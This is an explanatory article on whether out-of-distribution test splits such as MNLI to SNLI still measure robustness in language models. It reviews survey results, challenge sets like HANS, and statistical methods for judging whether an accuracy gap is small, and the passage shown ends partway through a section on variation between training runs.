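# When out-of-distribution test splits stop testing robustness, and how to check a split for a given model

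## What is an out-of-distribution test split meant to show?

Researchers usually test a machine-learning model on examples held back from its training dataset. A high score shows that the model can handle more material of the same kind, but not how it will perform on different material, as when a classifier trained on film reviews is used on restaurant reviews, or a diagnostic system built on patients from one city is used in another. To find out, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on a second from a different source. They conclude that the model is not robust if accuracy falls, and tend to conclude that it is robust if accuracy holds up.

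In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained T5-11B, a language model with about 11 billion parameters, on the language dataset MNLI and tested it on another, SNLI. The model labelled 91.46% of MNLI's held-out examples correctly and 90.16% of the SNLI examples, a drop of 1.30 percentage points. How much evidence of robustness this small drop provides depends on what the two datasets contain and what other data T5-11B had already learned from.

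### The task and the two datasets

Both datasets test natural language inference (NLI). The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes SNLI, a dataset built from photo captions. Crowd workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one. The dataset has 570,152 sentence pairs, divided almost evenly among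 the three labels.

Captions describe visible scenes in short sentences and seldom involve time, belief or possibility. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI to get past that limit. MNLI keeps the procedure of writing one hypothesis per label for each premise, but takes its premises from ten genres of American English, including government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. The average premise grew from 14.1 words to 22.3. MNLI has 433,000 pairs, and its training set covers only five of the ten genres. The "matched" test set uses the same five, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

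Four more annotators labelled every test pair in both datasets, and a label counts as correct if at least three of the five people chose it. About 2% of pairs have no such majority, and standard evaluations leave them out. The correct answers for MNLI's final test sets are not public, so studies such as *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) report accuracy on its development sets instead.

A split, then, is a pairing of one training dataset with one test dataset. The in-distribution (ID) test uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data, here MNLI. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source or process, here SNLI. The gap belongs to one model on one split:

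gap = ID accuracy − OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

The drop in score between two datasets depends on which one the model was trained on. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, trained the smaller language model RoBERTa-base on each dataset separately. Its score fell 4.4 points from MNLI to SNLI when it was trained on MNLI, and 12.2 points from SNLI to MNLI when it was trained on SNLI. A model can also score higher on the dataset it wasn't trained on. When they trained RoBERTa-base on RTE, a small inference dataset, it scored 75.1% on RTE and 82.0% on SNLI.

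On the split from MNLI to SNLI, three studies over six years give the following picture.

| Model | Study | MNLI (ID) | SNLI (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | Williams and colleagues, 2017 | 72.3% | 60.7% | 11.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | Arora and colleagues, 2021 | 84.8% | 80.4% | 4.4 |
| T5-11B | Gupta and colleagues, 2023 | 91.46% | 90.16% | 1.30 |

ESIM was a neural network close to the best available for SNLI in its day. The rows are not strictly comparable because the studies scored different held-out portions, and T5-11B had the smallest gap of the 19 models that Gupta and colleagues trained. Still, a strong model lost more than eleven points on this split in 2017, and by 2023 a strong model lost just over one. Gupta and colleagues found losses this small on 14 common splits, including this one.

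### Out of distribution relative to what?

ESIM learned to compare sentences largely from the inference pairs themselves. RoBERTa and T5 went through pretraining before they were trained on MNLI. Pretraining is training on a broad body of text, for example by predicting hidden words. Fine-tuning is further training on the labelled dataset of one task. T5-11B was fine-tuned with three passes through MNLI.

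This changes what "out of distribution" can mean. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the standard definition. Let X be the input and Y the correct output. A distribution shift exists when the joint probability of inputs and outputs differs between training and test:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y).

For ESIM, it is fairly clear what counts as training data. For a pretrained model, Yu and colleagues argue that a drop in test performance may reflect how far the test data are from the fine-tuning and pretraining data combined. A large body of web text may well include captions like those in SNLI, or copies of SNLI itself. Whether a dataset is out of distribution therefore depends on everything a particular model has learned from.

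Researchers can sometimes partly check that relation. When Gupta and colleagues tried the language model Mistral-7B without fine-tuning, they noted that, according to its release information, its instruction data left out the usual language-processing training sets. In another experiment they used Flan-T5, whose instruction training had included the training data for all but one of the tasks they tried. A test on one of the included tasks may still be worth running, but calling it out-of-distribution does not show that the material is new to the model.

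### Kinds of shift

The joint probability splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and either can change. From MNLI to SNLI, the inputs change from letters and phone calls to captions, while the rule that assigns labels should stay the same. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) assumes this because the two groups of annotators received very similar instructions. This is reasonable, though similar instructions do not guarantee identical judgements.

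A change in the relation between inputs and labels is a different problem. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences that each say a boat sank, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. Annotators will label the pair a contradiction if they assume both sentences describe the same event, and neutral if they don't. A model that had perfectly learned the first convention would fail on such pairs in a dataset that followed the second, and robustness to new vocabulary would not help. Yu and colleagues report that changes of this sort are common in tabular data because tables often lack a variable that affects the label. For example, two houses with identical entries can sell for different prices in two cities if the table doesn't include their state of repair.

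Changes in the inputs also differ among themselves. Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into background features, whose distribution is the same whatever the label, and semantic features, whose distribution depends on the label. Writing b for the first, s for the second and y for the label:

P(b | y) = P(b), but P(s | y) ≠ P(s).

These are the true probabilities, not the model's estimates of them. Their example of a background shift is the move from film reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay roughly the same, while "book" replaces "movie". Genre and writing style also count as background. A semantic shift changes the features that indicate the correct answer. Their clearest case is a class absent from training, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to a system that books flights.

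That example suits their aim of testing whether a system can detect unfamiliar inputs. It is less useful for testing accuracy, because a classifier with no label for vouchers cannot classify them correctly. Accuracy tests normally keep the same labels but change the evidence for them, as when people express approval differently in tweets and in film reviews. Real splits usually mix the two kinds of change, and Arora and colleagues sort each split by the dominant kind. They concede that dividing a text's features into two independent sets is a simplification.

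Training data often break that independence. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators who need to write a contradiction often just negate the premise. Words like "no" and "never" then predict the label "contradiction", although a sentence can contain "never" and still follow from the premise. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the task is called a shortcut. Word overlap is another shortcut in NLI, because a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is often entailed by it.

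A challenge set is a test set that someone wrote or selected to make models fail in a known way, often by including examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS uses sentence templates to produce pairs with high word overlap and no entailment, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". Other challenge sets alter existing examples. For c-IMDB, annotators changed film reviews as little as possible while reversing their sentiment, and part of the Stress Test adds the tautology "and true is true" to the end of hypotheses.

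Researchers have not consistently distinguished challenge sets from OOD tests. In the literature that Gupta and colleagues collected, HANS is used as both. They treat the two separately and, following Arora and colleagues, ask authors to state which type of shift they mean. This advice is sound because a model that fails on HANS has shown that it relies on word overlap, but it may still handle a new genre.

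### Datasets that recur

Most studies of language models under distribution shift use the same few dataset collections. Natural language inference and sentiment studies report accuracy. Most question-answering studies report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit when the model's answer shares words with the correct one.

| Task | Dataset | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | SNLI | Photo captions |
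| Inference | MNLI | Ten genres of written and spoken American English |
| Inference | RTE | Pairs from another domain, with two labels: entailment or not |
| Inference | DNLI | Sentences from dialogue |
| Inference (challenge sets) | HANS, ANLI, Stress Test | Templates; pairs written to defeat models; automatic edits |
| Sentiment | SST-2 | Short texts from film reviews |
| Sentiment | IMDB | Long film reviews by ordinary viewers |
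| Sentiment | Yelp | Reviews of restaurants and other businesses |
| Sentiment | Amazon Reviews | Product reviews, from software to beauty products |
| Question answering | SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia passages |
| Question answering | NewsQA | Questions about news articles |
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions | Questions that people typed into a search engine |
| Question answering | BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage |

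### From the gap to a conclusion

A large gap between ID and OOD accuracy is meant to show that some of what the model learned holds only for the source data. The model does well on the ID test but worse on the OOD test, even though the task is supposedly the same. A small gap is meant to show robustness, though Gupta and colleagues say only that close ID and OOD accuracy "suggests that the model is robust". They apply this reasoning only when a model exceeds 90% on the ID test and loses no more than three points on the OOD test. Below 90% on the ID test, they suspend judgement because a gap may open as ID accuracy improves.

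MNLI's own history supports this caution. Williams and colleagues designed the mismatched test to measure how well models handle unfamiliar genres. In their first experiments, ESIM scored 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched one. A simpler network, a BiLSTM, scored 66.9% on both but only 50.8% on SNLI. The BiLSTM was not robust, even though it was as accurate on the five unseen genres as on the five it was trained on. By 2023, Gupta and colleagues listed the mismatched set as an in-distribution test.

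Researchers also disagree about how large a gap has to be to count as poor generalization. Arora and colleagues remarked that the models tended to generalize well in their sentiment and inference results, which included a 4.4-point gap from MNLI to SNLI. Li and colleagues cite the same study, including the move to SNLI, as evidence that even large pretrained models generalize poorly to a new genre.

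Apart from the choice of threshold, the inference can fail in three ways: the study measures the gap badly, something other than the shift causes the gap, or the shift is not the one that matters.

The most ordinary of these problems is measurement noise. On a test of about 10,000 pairs, 1.30 points is about 130 answers, and retraining the model with a different random seed could change the score. Gupta and colleagues allow for this variation with a three-point margin, which they chose in advance and applied to every split.

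Even when measured accurately, the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy may not reflect the effect of the distribution shift, because one test may be easier than the other. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI when Williams and colleagues trained it on SNLI. Training it on MNLI instead lowered its SNLI accuracy by 26 points, more than twice the gap between the MNLI-trained model's scores on the two tests. Yu and colleagues also warn that heavy regularization, which uses techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, may shrink the gap merely by lowering ID accuracy.

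Even a small gap that is precisely measured and correctly explained is evidence only about the shift in that split. MNLI and SNLI differ in genre, but for both datasets, crowd workers were asked to write one hypothesis for each label. If this process leaves the same shortcuts in both, a model that relies on them will lose little performance between the two. By contrast, when Gupta and colleagues tested their 19 MNLI models on DNLI, which consists of dialogue, the smallest gap was 14.8 points.

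## Which language-processing splits no longer show a gap?

Most of the splits on which strong language models lose little or no accuracy are sentiment splits. The same is now true of MNLI to SNLI, a natural language inference split. Gupta and colleagues retrained 19 models on the splits researchers were using and still found large drops in paraphrase identification, reading comprehension and inference on dialogue. Those models date from 2019 to 2022, so the findings describe that generation. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 report results for newer models on some of the same splits.

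### The splits and models in the survey

Gupta and colleagues used Semantic Scholar to collect 177 papers on robustness and related subjects from the main language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2022. They noted by hand the training and test datasets in each paper. They kept the 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers with an OOD or challenge-set test, which left 101 splits.

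Three of the 13 are sentiment datasets (SST-2, IMDB and Yelp) and four are question-answering datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, NaturalQuestions and BoolQ). MNLI, SNLI and QNLI cover inference; in QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence answers a question. QQP and MRPC cover paraphrase identification, where a model decides whether two texts mean the same thing. FEVER covers claim verification, where a model checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The survey includes a split if researchers used it, whether or not anyone had shown that it was hard.

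The 19 models come from five families and range from 60 million to 13 billion parameters. RoBERTa (2019) and DeBERTa-v3 (2021) are encoders, which read the whole input and output a label. GPT-2 (2019) and OPT (2022) are decoders, which predict text one token at a time, and T5 (2020) combines the two designs. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each training dataset for three passes, using three random seeds for all but the largest models.

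### The 90% and three-point rule

Gupta and colleagues flag a split as a doubtful test of robustness if at least one of the 19 fine-tuned models has in-distribution accuracy above 90% and loses at most three points on the out-of-distribution test.

A split is a no-gap split for a named model if that model's gap on it lies within a stated margin. The rule therefore requires at least one of the 19 models to have a gap within that margin and to reach a minimum accuracy.

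Each point in the plot shows one model's accuracy on one split, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks equal ID and OOD accuracy, and a parallel line runs three percentage points below it. A vertical line marks 90% ID accuracy. Points above the lower diagonal and to the right of the vertical line meet the rule.

Splits whose points all fall below the lower diagonal still show a drop in accuracy, and Gupta and colleagues recommend them for research on OOD robustness. The ones with the lowest OOD accuracy, under 44%, all use challenge sets as test sets.

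Points above the lower diagonal but left of the 90% line are harder to interpret. OPT-13B, trained on FEVER, scored 78.75% on FEVER and 79.63% on FEVER-Symmetric v2, a test set from research on removing bias from fact-verification models. It did no worse on the new test, but it got about one claim in five wrong on both. A better model could still show a gap, so Gupta and colleagues say it is uncertain whether such splits are suitable for testing robustness.

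### The splits that met the rule, and some that nearly did

Fourteen splits met the rule. For each split, the detailed results list the model with the smallest gap, counting a higher OOD score as a negative gap. The table below shows the splits between ordinary datasets that met the rule, followed by four that came close. MNLI-hard is the part of MNLI left after removing pairs that a classifier can label from the hypothesis alone.

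| Training data → test data | Model | ID | OOD | Gap | Meets the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → Amazon Reviews | RoBERTa-Large | 92.43% | 94.89% | −2.46 | Yes |
| IMDB → Yelp | OPT-125M | 89.14% | 91.04% | −1.90 | Not with this model |
| SST-2 → Yelp | T5-11B | 95.99% | 97.45% | −1.46 | Yes |
| SST-2 → Amazon Reviews | T5-11B | 95.99% | 95.73% | 0.26 | Yes |
| IMDB → SST-2 | DeBERTa-v3-Base | 91.41% | 91.09% | 0.32 | Yes |
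| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | GPT-2 | 90.79% | 90.15% | 0.64 | Yes |
| SST-2 → IMDB | T5-11B | 95.99% | 95.30% | 0.69 | Yes |
| MNLI → SNLI | T5-11B | 91.46% | 90.16% | 1.30 | Yes |
| IMDB → Rotten Tomatoes | DeBERTa-v3-Base | 91.41% | 89.56% | 1.85 | Yes |
| MNLI → MNLI-hard | T5-11B | 91.46% | 88.43% | 3.03 | No |
| SNLI → MNLI (matched) | T5-3B | 92.16% | 88.86% | 3.30 | No |
| Yelp → IMDB | T5-3B | 98.62% | 94.80% | 3.82 | No |
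| Yelp → SST-2 | OPT-13B | 97.01% | 93.00% | 4.01 | No |

In the detailed results, the listed model itself meets the rule on 12 splits. The remaining two are probably IMDB to Yelp and MNLI to the lexical-overlap part of HANS. On both, the listed model scored just under 90% on the ID test, but a more accurate model with a slightly larger gap could have met the rule.

On that count, eight of the 14 are sentiment splits, and MNLI to SNLI is the only one that pairs two ordinary inference datasets. The other five use parts of challenge sets. Two of them test models on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, one after training on MNLI and the other after training on SNLI. The remaining three use the double negation, nominalization, and genitives and partitives categories of NLI Diagnostics, which tests one linguistic phenomenon at a time. Such a category may hold only a few dozen pairs, so a handful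 of answers could change whether it shows a gap. The 14 are also not a fraction of the 101 splits, because the list of 101 counts HANS and NLI Diagnostics once for each training dataset, while the results score their parts separately.

The sentiment result is the more secure of the two because it holds for several training and test datasets and does not depend on very large models. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, met the rule when trained on SST-2 and tested on Rotten Tomatoes. Gupta and colleagues consider worries about OOD failure especially overstated when a small model meets the rule, as happened on most of the flagged splits. Some of the shifts between datasets are also small, since SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes all consist of film reviews.

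Whether a near miss counts as a failure depends on exactly where the cutoff is set. MNLI to MNLI-hard missed it by 0.03 points. T5-3B failed the rule despite classifying 94.80% of IMDB reviews correctly after training on Yelp, while DeBERTa-v3-Base met it with 89.56% of Rotten Tomatoes reviews correct after training on IMDB. A margin in percentage points also doesn't account for relative changes in the error rate. T5-3B's error rate nearly quadrupled, from 1.38% on Yelp to 5.20% on IMDB, while T5-11B's rose by about 15%, from 8.54% on MNLI to 9.84% on SNLI.

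Swapping the training and test datasets can change whether a split shows a gap. Models trained on MNLI stayed within the margin when tested on SNLI, but no model trained on SNLI did so when tested on MNLI. The same is true of SST-2 and Yelp.

The rule also takes the most favourable of 19 models. This works for testing whether a split can still challenge the field, since one success shows that a solution exists, but it doesn't show whether another model would pass. For instance, the RoBERTa-base model that Arora and colleagues trained still showed a gap on MNLI to SNLI.

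### Where accuracy still fell

Sentiment classifiers transferred better between kinds of reviews than from reviews to short, informal messages. The smallest gap between IMDB and a set of Twitter posts was 7.81 points, for OPT-125M, which scored 89.14% on IMDB and 81.33% on the posts.

Paraphrase identification remained much harder. T5-11B scored 92.11% on QQP, which consists of pairs of questions, but 50.81% on PAWS-QQP. The pairs in PAWS-QQP were made by scrambling words, so they look alike but may differ in meaning, and a model that judges meaning by shared words will do badly on them. On the split from QQP to a collection of Twitter paraphrases, OPT-125M fell from 88.80% to 85.56%, narrowly missing both conditions of the rule. For claim verification, OPT-13B fell from 78.75% on FEVER to 74.48% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric.

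In natural language inference, every model was much less accurate on the dialogue dataset DNLI than on in-distribution test data. Among models trained on SNLI, T5-Large had the smallest gap, at 30.85 points (91.20% to 60.35%). This was about twice the smallest gap among models trained on MNLI, which covers more genres. Gupta and colleagues recommend training on MNLI and testing on DNLI in future work, and criticise GLUE-X, a benchmark for OOD evaluation, for including SNLI but not DNLI.

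None of the reading-comprehension splits met the rule. These are the smallest gaps for several tests of models trained on SQuAD, measured in F1:

| Test data | Model | F1 on SQuAD (ID) | F1 on test data (OOD) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | OPT-13B | 91.33 | 83.56 | 7.77 |
| NewsQA | OPT-13B | 91.33 | 66.50 | 24.83 |
| NaturalQuestions | OPT-6.7B | 91.79 | 65.63 | 26.16 |
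| RACE (school examinations) | T5-11B | 93.80 | 57.05 | 36.75 |

Some of the reading-comprehension results look extraordinarily good only because the model did badly on its ID test. T5-Large, trained on NewsQA, scored 21.78 on NewsQA and 87.92 on SQuAD, so its OOD score was 66 points higher. But OPT-6.7B reached 60.33 on NewsQA after the same kind of training, so T5-Large's ID score was poor. Listing the model with the smallest gap favours models with poor ID scores. The 90% condition keeps such cases out of the flagged group, and they are one reason to report both accuracies alongside any gap.

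### Challenge sets and a better training set

For challenge sets, Gupta and colleagues considered only models with at least 85% accuracy on the ID test, or an F1 of at least 85 for reading comprehension, reasoning that people might deploy models this accurate. Sentiment classifiers passed here too, with the best scoring 94.5% on the edited film reviews of c-IMDB, only 2.1 points below its ID accuracy.

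Inference models did well on some challenge sets and badly on others. HANS has three parts, each built around a different shortcut:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, in any order.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The lawyer slept" does not follow from "The doctor near the lawyer slept".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "The judge slept" does not follow from "If the judge slept, the lawyer left".

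The best scores on the three parts of HANS were 98.9% on lexical overlap, 70.3% on subsequence and 71.2% on constituent, where guessing would give about 50%. The paper's summary of challenge sets also lists 98.9% for the whole of HANS, but this repeats the lexical-overlap result. The paper's other tables give the average of the three parts as the overall figure, which here would be at most about 80%, even if one model had achieved all three best scores. The 98.9% wrongly suggests that models had solved HANS, when they still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong in two of its parts.

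Training length may account for some of these failures. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base, an older encoder, on MNLI for three passes to match earlier work, but notes that training beyond ten passes significantly improved HANS accuracy in every setting. Gupta and colleagues also used three passes, having found that number sufficient in preliminary experiments. Their HANS scores therefore reflect a common training recipe and may not be the best those models could achieve.

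The training data are another possible cause, since MNLI and SNLI contain well-known shortcuts. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, an inference dataset that crowd workers and a language model created together. The table compares this model with the best result from any sufficiently accurate model trained on MNLI, SNLI or QNLI.

| Challenge set | Best model trained on older data | T5-11B trained on WANLI |
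|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3% | 97.8% |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2% | 79.1% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 66.0% | 70.1% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 49.6% | 52.7% |
| SNLI CAD (minimally edited SNLI pairs) | 82.9% | 76.2% |
| SNLI-hard | 85.5% | 74.1% |
| MNLI-hard (matched) | 88.4% | 79.3% |
| Stress Test, weakest part | 76.8% | 43.2% |

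One model trained on WANLI beat the best of many others by 27.5 points on the subsequence part of HANS. It also did somewhat better on ANLI, but still got nearly half of the third-round pairs wrong.

For the other challenge sets, the claim that WANLI made the model more robust rests on the gap. The model's ID accuracy was 78.3%, below the 85% that Gupta and colleagues required of the other models, and they say they waived the requirement for this one. On SNLI-hard, its gap was 4.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the best model trained on older data, but its accuracy was 11.4 points lower. A user who needed correct answers on SNLI-hard would therefore choose the older training data. The HANS result supports the idea that better data weakens word-overlap shortcuts, but the SNLI-hard result mainly shows that low ID accuracy can make a gap look better.

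Results on reading comprehension were also mixed. The best model scored an F1 of 92.5 on SQuAD-hard, but 84.1 on AddSent, which adds a distracting sentence, and 64.1 on Quoref, which requires working out what pronouns and other expressions refer to.

### A model that learned from eight examples

A model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples can easily learn the peculiarities of one dataset, so Gupta and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting with Mistral-7B, a decoder from 2023. The prompt contained eight labelled examples, and the model's parameters did not change.

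Only sentiment splits met both conditions of the rule. With examples from IMDB, Mistral-7B scored 95.10% on IMDB, 97.48% on Yelp, 95.94% on Amazon Reviews, 93.69% on SST-2 and 92.40% on Rotten Tomatoes. With SST-2 as the ID dataset, it scored 93.23% on SST-2 and 93.22% on IMDB. This second comparison needs some caution because the paper also reports an ID accuracy of 65.94% on SST-2 when the OOD test is Yelp. The two SST-2 scores should match if they come from the same prompt and test set.

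The rule has a minimum accuracy because a model that has barely learned a task has little accuracy to lose when the data change. On inference, for example, Mistral-7B scored 59.86% on MNLI and 59.52% on SNLI, a gap of 0.34 points. T5-11B had a larger gap, 1.30 points, but its accuracy was about 30 points higher on both datasets. Mistral-7B also scored between 54.3% and 58.9% on the three parts of HANS, not far above guessing.

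### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies cover only some of these splits and train their models differently, so their figures cannot directly replace those in the survey's table. They still help show whether the survey's conclusions hold for other models.

Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, studied distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their students were a DeBERTa-v3 encoder with about 71 million parameters and a Qwen2.5 decoder with about 494 million. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned larger decoders from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples of MNLI or SNLI. Chance accuracy in their tests is 50%, compared with about 33% for the usual three inference labels, so their scores are not directly comparable with those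 of the 2023 survey.

| Training data → test data | Model | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → Yelp | DeBERTa-v3 student | 92.73% | 91.39% | 1.34 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | Qwen2.5 student | 93.46% | 84.69% | 8.77 |
| MNLI → SNLI | DeBERTa-v3 student | 82.02% | 78.26% | 3.76 |
| MNLI → SNLI | Qwen2.5 student | 81.88% | 78.25% | 3.63 |
| MNLI → SNLI | OPT-30B | 89.0% | 86.8% | 2.2 |
| MNLI → SNLI | OLMo2-32B | 87.4% | 81.8% | 5.6 |
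| SNLI → MNLI | OPT-30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 10.1 |
| SNLI → MNLI | OLMo2-32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 13.9 |

SST-2 to Yelp was among the clearest successes in 2023, and the smaller student still meets the 90% and three-point rule on it. The Qwen2.5 student has about seven times as many parameters and slightly higher in-distribution accuracy, but it lost nearly nine points. A researcher who dropped this split because T5-11B had passed would have missed that loss.

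In these two studies, no model trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI reached 90% on the ID test, so none meets the rule. The gaps for OPT-30B and OLMo2-32B are also imprecise because their SNLI accuracy varied widely across three training runs. The difference between directions is clearer because both models lost at least ten points when trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, which agrees with the survey's finding that this direction is harder.

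The splits already known to be difficult remained difficult. After ordinary distillation on MNLI, both students scored about 52% on HANS. The two larger decoders scored between 58.8% and 66.7% on it, depending on the model and the training dataset. In reading comprehension, the DeBERTa-v3 student's F1 fell from 70.64 on SQuAD-v2 to 39.47 on NewsQA and 28.23 on NaturalQuestions.

Kannangara and Dutta also proposed a training method to improve such results. It paraphrases each training example several times and gives more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stays the same. For the DeBERTa-v3 student, the method raised F1 on NewsQA to 55.11 but lowered it on SQuAD-v2 to 51.40, so the student now scored higher on the OOD test than on the in-distribution one. More than half of the change in the gap came from the loss on SQuAD-v2. For the Qwen2.5 student trained on SST-2 and tested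 out of distribution on Yelp, the method lowered accuracy on both tests but narrowed the gap from 8.8 points to 6.5.

Increasing the MNLI data used with this method from 5,000 to 50,000 examples raised the DeBERTa-v3 student's accuracy from 83.27% to 87.37% on MNLI and from 79.73% to 82.72% on SNLI. The gap between the two widened slightly, from 3.5 to 4.7 points, though not steadily. This is weak support for the concern that a gap can open as ID accuracy improves. Accuracy on HANS rose much more, from 51.98% to 68.19%, so the gain on SNLI was a poor guide to the gain on HANS.

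It is less clear which kinds of model now transfer best. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* reports higher OOD performance for its encoder than for its decoder. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) finds the opposite for recent large language models, with decoders substantially more robust than encoders. It also finds that fine-tuning on inference data raises ID accuracy but greatly lowers OOD performance. Both results can be right, because a 494-million-parameter student does not represent a large commercial model well. Even so, neither a model's type nor its size is enough to predict whether a given split will show a gap.

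## How certain is it that a gap is small?

Under the 90% and three-point rule, one success among 19 models is enough to flag a split. A researcher who wants to know about a particular model has to test that model. Even then, a measured gap of two points doesn't prove that the true gap is below three, because both accuracies are estimates that would change somewhat with a different sample of test examples or a second training run.

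### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a model answers a proportion p of m test examples correctly. If the examples are independent, the variance of p is p(1 − p)/m. The ID and OOD tests contain different examples, so their variances add up, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum:

SE = √[ p_ID(1 − p_ID)/m_ID + p_OOD(1 − p_OOD)/m_OOD ].

T5-11B scored 91.46% on MNLI and 90.16% on SNLI, a gap of 1.30 percentage points. MNLI's matched development set has 9,815 pairs, and its mismatched development set and SNLI's test set each have about 9,800 pairs with a majority label. With sets of this size, the standard error of the gap is 0.41 points, so the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, is 1.30 ± 0.81 points.

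Smaller tests are much less precise. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, warns that a two-point difference on a few thousand examples is often within the noise. SST-2's development set has only 872 sentences, so an accuracy of 91% on it has a standard error of almost one point. The standard error of the gap is larger because it also includes the error from the other test.

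The formula also assumes that examples are independent. In MNLI and SNLI, several hypotheses usually share a premise, and a model that misreads the premise may get all of them wrong. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction that adds the covariance between examples from the same source. According to *evalci*, this correction can more than triple the standard error when an evaluation repeatedly samples a model's answer to the same question. With groups of three hypotheses, it multiplies the standard error by at most √3, about 1.7, and reaches that only if the model always gets all three right or all three wrong.

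### Testing for a small gap

A difference is statistically significant if chance would seldom produce one so large when the true difference is zero. A non-significant result does not show that the difference is small. Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 examples right on the ID test and 87 of 100 on the OOD test. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3.5 to 13.5 points, so the result is not significant, but the true gap could easily be ten points. Conversely, T5-11B's gap of 1.30 points is small but significant, because it is more than three standard errors from zero.

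In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) recommend an equivalence test for claims that two things perform equally well. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which starts by assuming no difference, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, and the data have to rule this out. Knopov and Shvai compare training methods, where a difference in either direction matters, so they run two one-sided tests, which is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

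For a gap, usually only the upper side matters, because higher accuracy on the OOD test is not a robustness failure. The test then has three steps:

1. Choose the margin before seeing the results.
2. Calculate the upper bound of the gap, which is the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors. This is the top of the 90% interval, and it falls below the true gap in only about 5% of samples.
3. Conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin only if the upper bound is below the margin.

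If the bottom of the interval is above the margin, the gap is too large. If the interval contains the margin, the data are inconclusive. The table applies these rules to five results from Gupta and colleagues with a three-point margin, assuming that they scored the standard test sets.

| Training data → test data | Model | Gap | SE | 90% interval | Gap below 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → SNLI | T5-11B | 1.30 | 0.41 | 0.6 to 2.0 | Yes |
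| SST-2 → IMDB | T5-11B | 0.69 | 0.68 | −0.4 to 1.8 | Yes |
| SNLI → MNLI (mismatched) | T5-3B | 3.29 | 0.42 | 2.6 to 4.0 | Undecided |
| SNLI → NLI Diagnostics, nominalization | T5-11B | 2.84 | 5.85 | −6.8 to 12.5 | Undecided |
| Yelp → IMDB | T5-3B | 3.82 | 0.15 | 3.6 to 4.1 | No |

The split from SNLI to mismatched MNLI failed the survey's rule, but by less than one standard error. The measured gap was 3.29 points, with a 95% interval of ± 0.82, so the true gap may well be above or below three points. For two tests of about 9,800 examples and accuracies near 90%, a measured gap has to be below about 2.3 points to clearly pass and above about 3.7 to clearly fail.

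The nominalization result met the survey's rule, but T5-11B's score of 89.29% corresponds to 25 correct answers out of 28. The formula is only rough for so few examples, but the result is compatible with both no gap and a gap of ten points, so it isn't a good reason to retire the test.

T5-11B's result from MNLI to SNLI is much more certain. Even if shared premises had the largest possible effect and multiplied the standard error by 1.7, the upper bound on the gap would be 2.5 points.

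### Variation between training runs

These intervals treat the trained model as fixed. Fine-tuning the same pretrained model with another random seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added parameters, so it produces a slightly different classifier.

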